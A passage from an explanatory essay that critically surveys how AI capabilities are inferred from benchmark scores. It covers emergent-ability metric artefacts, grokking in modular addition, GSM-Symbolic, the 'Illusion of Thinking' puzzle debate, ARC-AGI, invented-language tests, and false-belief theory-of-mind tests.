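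| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance a token is right | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, while the exact-match score stays near zero for two rows and then climbs. The contrast is sharper on a small test. With 100 questions, the smallest model would score exactly zero about 97 per cent of the time, and a reader might conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

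The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote. If a model that gets one token right is more likely to get the next one right, the exact-match score will be higher than the formula predicts, and the curve will have a different shape.

Multiple-choice tests can also produce jumps because a model gets a point only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. If the most likely wrong option is at 0.33, a rise from 0.32 to 0.34 for the correct option can turn a zero into a one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the benchmark score as the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. That probability rises sharply only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If they cross at widely different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though the score on each question jumps from zero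 to one.

### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as models grew. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate expected from compounding errors.

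The finding about small models counts directly against the claim that they lacked the ability. The evidence that scores rise smoothly with model size is weaker, because only four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had reported that GPT-3's addition scores jumped at 13 billion parameters for three-digit numbers and at 175 billion for four- or five-digit numbers. A line through the four points could miss a real jump between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

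The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92 per cent of cases. These may also be among the most common metrics, so that share alone is hard to interpret. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and a sudden change in the model should have affected the other scores too.

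Schaeffer and colleagues looked for candidates using an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring model sizes. This score can miss large jumps. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 90 have an emergence score of 80, while 10, 20, 30 and 90 have one of only 8, despite ending with a jump of 60 points. The hand-made list matters because it doesn't depend on this formula.

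"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers so many results to search through. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations (the paper's estimate is about a million).

The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, success appeared suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can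 produce a jump, but not that metrics produced the jumps reported in language models.

### Exact answers and real thresholds

Some researchers replied that people may need an exact answer. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes Koyejo's approach, which gives partial credit for a near miss, so 376 scores higher than −9.34 as an answer to 100 plus 278. Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Payroll software that gets nine out of ten digits right still pays people the wrong amount. For such uses, exact match is the proper metric, and a jump in it is a real change in the model's usefulness, whatever happened inside the model.

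A jump may remain hard to predict even after someone has explained it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the objection doesn't predict which metrics will show abrupt gains, or when. Wei and colleagues had raised a similar problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even while the task scores were flat, but this did not let them predict where the scores would rise sharply. They also suggested that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual progress, but considered this at best a partial explanation because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

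In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether jumps still appear when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted their scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

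Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities across all options, improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying correct answers. With four options, a model that gives a probability of 1 to an option chosen at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking out the correct one. This weakens part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case, since they had relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear.

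Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below the threshold, which is more a bend in the curve than a jump. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part would still have missed the rise. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. They also did not apply continuous metrics to the word problems. The threshold does not explain the change, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and could fall for many reasons.

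A model's design can also create a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This task is a clear counterexample to the idea that every jump is produced by the scoring method, although the published jumps may have had other causes.

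### Luck in training

Most plots of this kind show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

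Suppose a run has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at the smallest of three model sizes, 50 per cent at the next and 70 per cent at the largest. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the jump is equally likely to come at the second size or the third. The researcher would probably report that size as the ability's threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum, since no single-layer model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

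The two groups remained when a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, replaced exact match. So the choice of metric does not explain these jumps. Nor does the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size, because models of the same size, trained on the same data, could end up in either group.

Retraining large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of small Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split in both loss and accuracy. One group had accuracy near zero, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The models near zero had not learned to give an answer in the multiple-choice format. A reader who saw only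 the accuracy could mistake a difference in following the format for a difference in knowledge. The experiment only imitates full training, and it is still unknown how often luck explains jumps in the largest models.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

The objection that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric can also lead people to treat scores as an account of capabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a change of metric can turn a sharp curve into a smooth one, and in their abstract they contrast the effect of the metric with "fundamental changes in models with scale". But the smooth curve is also only a series of scores. In their limitations section, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI concluded in an article that nobody need worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident, and quoted Schaeffer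 as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". Evidence about arithmetic and BIG-Bench tasks can't support a forecast that broad.

The claim of smoothness has also become stronger in retelling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the underlying metrics as following a "smooth, predictable power law across scales", but Schaeffer and colleagues had introduced the power law only as an illustration and wrote that their argument did not require it.

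A smooth average can hide many abrupt changes. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, for example, the loss falls smoothly even though a model gains its skills one at a time. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the average over 200 runs rose fairly steadily, while individual runs mostly failed or mostly succeeded.

Later studies have looked for breaks in several measurements at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such breaks in continuous measures during training and takes them as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. Agreement between measures makes a scoring artefact less likely, but some of them, such as word length, describe the model's output and don't reveal what changed inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains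 some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

### A circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured a small transformer's scores and also worked out how it solved its task. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

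The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. For a frequency *k*, it represents *a* by the sine and cosine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is at its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum. With one frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998. The network adds the cosines for five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one generally scores worse on the others.

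Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. They also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the test loss fell.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could follow it through training by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with those frequencies taken out. Both measures changed gradually before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the circuit for rotation while the memorised answers were still in place. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights, later removed the memorised part, and test accuracy jumped during this phase. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up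 study, noise from the memorised solution had until then hampered the general one.

In this network, a sudden gain came from a mechanism that had formed gradually. A continuous metric would not have revealed this, because the test loss also stayed high and then fell sharply. But the study is of limited help in explaining the 2022 plots, where the jumps appeared between models of different sizes rather than during the training of one tiny network. Nobody has traced the circuits behind those jumps in comparable detail.

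Even for modular addition, a network's score doesn't show which mechanism it has learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The tools for finding a mechanism can also mislead. Researchers who studied modular multiplication with the Fourier transform suited to addition found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a quite different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats the analysis with a transform suited to multiplication and finds a few clear frequencies, so the apparent disorder came from the choice of transform. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

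## Benchmark scores taken as proof or disproof of reasoning

Nobody has yet worked out how a large language model solves a word problem in the detail that Nanda and colleagues achieved for modular addition. People who argue about whether these models reason therefore rely mostly on scores, citing high ones on hard problems as proof or low ones on easy problems as disproof.

### School mathematics

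GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, did much to link the word "reasoning" to a test score. Each problem takes a few steps of simple arithmetic, and OpenAI presented the set as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that large models solved many more such problems when the prompt contained examples with written-out steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 92 per cent on GSM8K. People solve these problems by reasoning, so it seemed natural to say that a program that solves them also reasons.

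In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) objects to inferring a model's cognitive abilities from its benchmark scores. Computers have long played chess and proved theorems, which takes intelligence in people, using methods that give them no general intelligence. He criticises the World Economic Forum for concluding that models had overtaken people at various cognitive tasks because they had outscored people on the benchmarks for those tasks.

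In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a perturbation test on GSM8K, changing details that should not matter if a model has the ability being tested. They turned the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, keeping the steps to the answer the same. According to Fodor, accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. They also added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. For example, a problem about the price of twelve pencils might mention that three of them were short. Accuracy then fell by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to write out lengthy working, or "thinking", before it answers).

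A model that only recalled stored answers would get nearly all the renumbered problems wrong, so a fall of a few points suggests that the models mostly weren't relying on recall. They may have gained a little from having seen the originals, or the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder. The larger falls show that the models' success depended on problems containing only relevant information, as schoolbook problems usually do. They don't show that the models failed to reason, since a pupil who leaves the three short pencils out of the count may have reasoned correctly from the assumption that a teacher would mention them only if they mattered.

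These models were from 2024, but results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that sets new problems every year, suggest something similar about the reasoning models of early 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while the models did worse. The older problems may have been in the models' training data.

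### Mechanisms inferred from errors

Fodor concludes that language models learn superficial heuristics instead of the structure of a problem, and that reasoning models mimic steps from their training data. Part of his evidence is more benchmark scores. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65 per cent of the published physics questions correctly but only 26 per cent of newly generated ones. The gap is good evidence that the first score was inflated, but it doesn't identify a heuristic. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, models did about as well on the hardest questions as on the easier ones, whereas human experts' lead over non-experts was twice as large on the hardest. This suggests the models approach the questions differently from people, but it doesn't show how.

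He also cites studies that come closer to identifying a mechanism. In one, BERT was nearly perfect on logic problems generated the same way as its training problems. When the researchers generated problems from the same space by a different method, its accuracy on the harder ones dropped close to chance. They then found that BERT had been using statistical quirks of its training problems. In another study, training a Llama model to write out its steps on an arithmetic task raised its accuracy from 79 to 95 per cent. With meaningless filler in place of the steps, it still scored 94 per cent. The content of the written steps therefore mattered little, though the model may have done equivalent work internally.

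Fodor often treats a low score on altered problems as evidence that a model relies on heuristics, but he doesn't accept a high score as reasoning without evidence of a mechanism. He was writing in February 2025 and noted that reasoning models were too new for much to have been published about them. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, cite OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that such models can reason beyond their training data to some extent. If the claim holds up, the model can't have copied the proof, because no earlier proof existed.

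Researchers can also apply the word "reasoning" to part of a statistical model fitted to test answers. In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini questions from GPQA and varied which of the four positions held the correct option. They then fitted a model that divides the answers into shares for memorisation, reasoning and guessing. For them, reasoning means reaching the same answer wherever the correct option appears. But a model that had memorised the wording of the correct option would also choose it in every position. Radha and Goktas acknowledge that other divisions are possible, yet they conclude that accuracy often overstates a model's reasoning. Their data show how much position affects the answers, but the rest of their conclusion depends on the names they gave the shares.

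### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument from failure appeared in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, chose four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two were Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of checkers swap places, and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks.

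Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote less thinking, although they had plenty of tokens left. In Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, they failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", and some critics of AI took the paper as proof that such models don't reason.

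### Replies about the test

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the failures to the design of the test. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where models received zeros on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes.

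Lawsen also points to the length of the answers. The models had to list every move, at about ten tokens per move, within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The output limit makes success impossible with 13 or more discs, and the revised paper stops at 12. But the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 discs, where a full list of moves would use only about 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. In a separate replication, a model broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model that stops on purpose scores zero in a simulator, as does one that loses track of the moves. However, *Limits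 of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer broke off early in a rerun with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models.

Lawsen's comment adds an objection to the Blocks World test, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions would have tried to solve a much harder problem than the one it was scored on.

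As an alternative test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen takes the result as evidence that the models understand the algorithm. But as Shojaee and colleagues point out in their reply to critics, Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could write the program from memory.

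In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around 8 discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from 4 discs and often moving discs back and forth without breaking a rule. In River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves few ways across. These results come from one model and ten trials per puzzle, but they suggest that output length explains little of the failure at 8 discs, and that a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

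### Errors that add up

Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. Even a model that got each move right 99.99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would have about a 4 per cent chance of a perfect solution.

This account fits the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. If a model already has the algorithm but makes errors carrying it out, supplying it again won't prevent those errors. *LEAD* (2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, cites other recent work that attributes such failures more to execution than to planning.

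A fixed chance of error per move does not explain why the models failed so early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time. If that means 95 per cent of the time, its accuracy per move was about 99.8 per cent, and at that rate it would solve the 8-disc puzzle about two times in three. But Shojaee and colleagues report that reasoning models begin to collapse at 8 discs and typically make their first mistake after about 40 moves. Claude could also go wrong sooner on a bigger puzzle, before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, whereas a fixed chance of error per move would not depend on the number of discs.

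The account also does not explain the failures in River Crossing, where three pairs need only 11 moves. A model that solved an 11-move puzzle just 4 per cent of the time would have to be as little as 75 per cent accurate on each move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of this puzzle because it is rare on the web. Not all reasoning models of the time had this difficulty, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat.

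Accumulated errors also can't explain the drop in thinking tokens. Shojaee and colleagues read it as a basic limit on how models scale their effort, while Lawsen thinks the models choose to abbreviate. Dellibarda Varela's team saw a similar drop even when each request called for only a few moves, which counts against Lawsen's explanation. They suggest the model implicitly recognises a hopeless task. A token count cannot show whether a model has given up, recognised anything or settled on a wrong answer early.

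Some critics blamed the failures on the random way models pick each token. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 at a setting where it always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the 8-disc puzzles, compared with 18 per cent when it picked tokens randomly. This rules out random choice as the main cause, though a model that always picks the most probable token can still make mistakes that accumulate.

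Koplow and colleagues measured how accuracy per step changes as a task gets longer. Their test asks a model to reconstruct a hidden logical formula from data, one term at a time. The researchers supply all the earlier terms correctly and score only the next one, so mistakes can't carry over from one step to the next. As the number of earlier terms grew, accuracy on the next term collapsed in both small and leading models, though the leading models handled more terms before this happened. Each new term requires the model to cancel out the effects of the earlier ones, so errors could still accumulate within a single step. Even so, the result shows that accuracy per step need not stay constant.

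The collapse did not occur when the models could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues would not count that as reasoning, just as a student who lets software solve an integral does not show an understanding of integration. Koplow and colleagues see the code as a way to carry out part of the reasoning outside the model, which would make it more like pencil and paper. The two groups could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model reasons, because they differ over what counts as part of the reasoner.

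### ARC-AGI and a definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a definition and built a test to fit it. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In much simplified form, for each task

intelligence ∝ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure averages this over many tasks. A chess program that needed millions of games to become strong has great skill but, by this definition, little intelligence.

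Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what objects are and how to count, and practice on old puzzles should help little because the rules differ. Fodor notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles before it achieved its high scores. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that training counts as experience, so the scores imply less intelligence than the same scores would without it.

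ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A score on a test like this can depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, its memory and how it manages context (the text available to the model while it works).

If a model scores higher with a new harness, it may have had the ability all along and needed only to keep useful notes in view, or the harness may supply part of the ability. Chollet's definition suggests how to tell these apart. If engineers built the harness for long tasks in general, it counts as part of a system that learns new games efficiently. If they tuned it to games like these, their own knowledge counts as prior knowledge and the estimate of intelligence should fall. Evaluators could check by running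 the model with the old and new harnesses on quite different unfamiliar tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, lists how to divide credit for a result between the harness and the model among the problems where the field most needs progress.

Even a perfect score on the games would not establish general intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition averages over a range of tasks and the test covers only one kind.

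In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against measuring intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to choose a model for office work by its ARC score. It is weaker evidence against Chollet, who set out to measure how efficiently a system learns, because a system could learn new puzzles quickly and still write answers that people dislike. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, using average performance over a distribution of tasks together with how success falls as tasks get harder. This avoids claims about a hidden trait, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide which are harder.

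### A positive case from invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) infer what language models can do from their test results. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, popularly describes language models as programs that stitch together patterns of words without meaning. The 2026 paper tests a strong version of this description, in which surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model writes.

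The researchers described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, which they ran with and without thinking. They gave no examples of correct output and wrote rules whose correct output would be very unlikely in ordinary text. Each model produced 50 answers per rule. The researchers argue that a model that follows such a rule must represent what the instruction means.

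The study's best control separates the effect of seeing rare letter pairs from the effect of being told to use them. One prompt asked for an ordinary story. A second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's answers was zero for the first prompt, 0.2 per cent for the second and 57 per cent for the third, so the model was not just echoing the list. The control is imperfect because the prompts also differed in other ways. Llama, the only model in the study not further trained to follow instructions, used hardly more rare pairs when told to use them than when it had merely seen them, and chance could explain the difference.

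The instruction here was new, and saying which results obey it requires referring to its meaning. This counts against a possible reply from defenders of the strong parrot view, that texts often contain an instruction followed by a result that obeys it and the models reproduce this pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that models learn from statistics and that no sharp line separates surface patterns from abstract ones, but they dispute the claim that models never get beyond the surface.

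In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning and feel random. Every model then chose verbs that were less similar in meaning to the main verbs, which an account based only on letters or endings would not predict. A third version requiring closely related verbs would have shown whether the models could also increase the similarity.

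The hardest task combined about 17 rules for translating sentences into numbers and punctuation marks, and the prompt and correct answer shared no symbols. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had zero. Qwen with thinking sometimes matched the key exactly, which seems unlikely to happen by chance or by copying pieces of the prompt. It might have seen the task before, but when the researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, they found only one, in unrelated contexts. They could not search GPT-4o's undisclosed training data, and a search for exact strings would miss a similar task worded differently.

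The controls support the claim that at least one model can apply new and complicated rules in a way that surface patterns don't explain. They give weaker support to the claim that the strong parrot view fails even for models without instruction training, because Llama is the only such model in the study and showed the least reliable effects. Zimmerman and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated reasoning and that correct output does not show how a model produced it.

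The researchers' argument that performance fell as the rules became more complex, as it should if the models were working from meaning, is less convincing. The hardest tasks were also those whose answers looked least like English, so the same order of difficulty would be expected if the models relied on familiar patterns. The researchers themselves note that the harder tasks tended to have answers that split into more and smaller tokens.

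The same ambiguity affects their criticism of standard benchmarks. They contrast the models' poor results on invented languages with high published scores, such as GPT-4's on GSM8K (they tested GPT-4o, a later model), and suspect that the benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. The benchmarks may well be at fault, but the models may also have understood the rules and had trouble producing such unfamiliar strings. Zimmerman and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether a model has failed to grasp a rule or can't write out the result.

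## Psychological tests made for people and given to language models

Psychologists have spent decades working out what their tests reveal about people, so those tests might seem a firmer basis for judging a model than word problems or puzzles. The most disputed are tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others and predict their actions from them.

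### The false-belief task

In the Sally-Anne task, the classic test of this ability, a child watches two dolls. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble, and also where it really is, to check that the child has followed the story. A child who considers only the facts will name the box both times. The child has to keep Sally's false belief apart from the truth to answer that Sally will look in the basket.

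One correct answer is weak evidence, since a child who guessed between the two places would be right half the time. Psychologists can infer more from a pattern of correct answers because of what they know about children. Young children have not read descriptions of the experiment, and they learn from far less language than a model does. They also understand related things, such as that people can see into an open container and that some people are more trustworthy than others. A child who passes has therefore probably worked out what Sally believes, because a child has few other ways to reach the answer.

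*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses another test, the mirror test, to show why this reasoning may not carry over to machines. Researchers put a red dot on a child's or an animal's forehead and watch whether it touches its own forehead or its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

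### The bag of popcorn

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested models on 40 false-belief stories. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. His explanation was that human writing is full of characters with differing beliefs, so a model trained to predict text would benefit from keeping track of them.

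In one test story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When asked to continue a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look for the cat in the basket.

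In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to these stories that should have reversed the answers, or at least made the old answers unlikely.

| Change to the story | Correct belief | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate | 98% |
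| A friend Sam trusts has told her the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box | Box | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket | 99% |

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly answered a question about a story in which Natalie leaves the room before someone moves her ring, but failed on a simpler story in which she never leaves. The model seems to have followed the usual plot of such stories, in which the character leaves before the object is moved.

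Ullman tested only a handful of stories and did not estimate how often such failures occur. He argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument is convincing when the failure has no other likely explanation. But one of the failures he first reported was caused by an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model's most likely answer was correct.

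Kosinski responded to such criticism by making the test harder. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he gave each story three control versions in which the character's belief is true. Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He also reversed all four versions, so that the bag held chocolate and the label said "popcorn". Each of the eight versions came with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task, so one that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail.

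GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the revised tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent. Like exact match, this all-or-nothing scoring widens the gap between models. If errors are independent, the two scores correspond to about 98 and 90 per cent of individual questions answered correctly. Kosinski again compared the best result with that of six-year-olds, but the children in those earlier studies had not taken his new tasks.

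In the version of the popcorn story where the cousin had told Sam about the contents, GPT-4 answered correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 had failed a version with a very similar change. Kosinski reports that the models' training data predated September 2021, before Ullman published his changes. But Hu and colleagues warn that companies can keep updating closed models on the questions users send them, so a model that passes later may have been trained on the test.

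*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers may have trained newer models to solve false-belief tasks. It proposes using transparent containers as a check, because a model trained on the standard stories should still wrongly attribute a false belief to a character who can see inside. That error would suggest that the model had learned the plot, but the model could have learned the plot from ordinary text rather than special training. The paper also calls for tasks with a radically different structure, which would better test whether a model depends on the familiar plot.

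### People make some of the same mistakes

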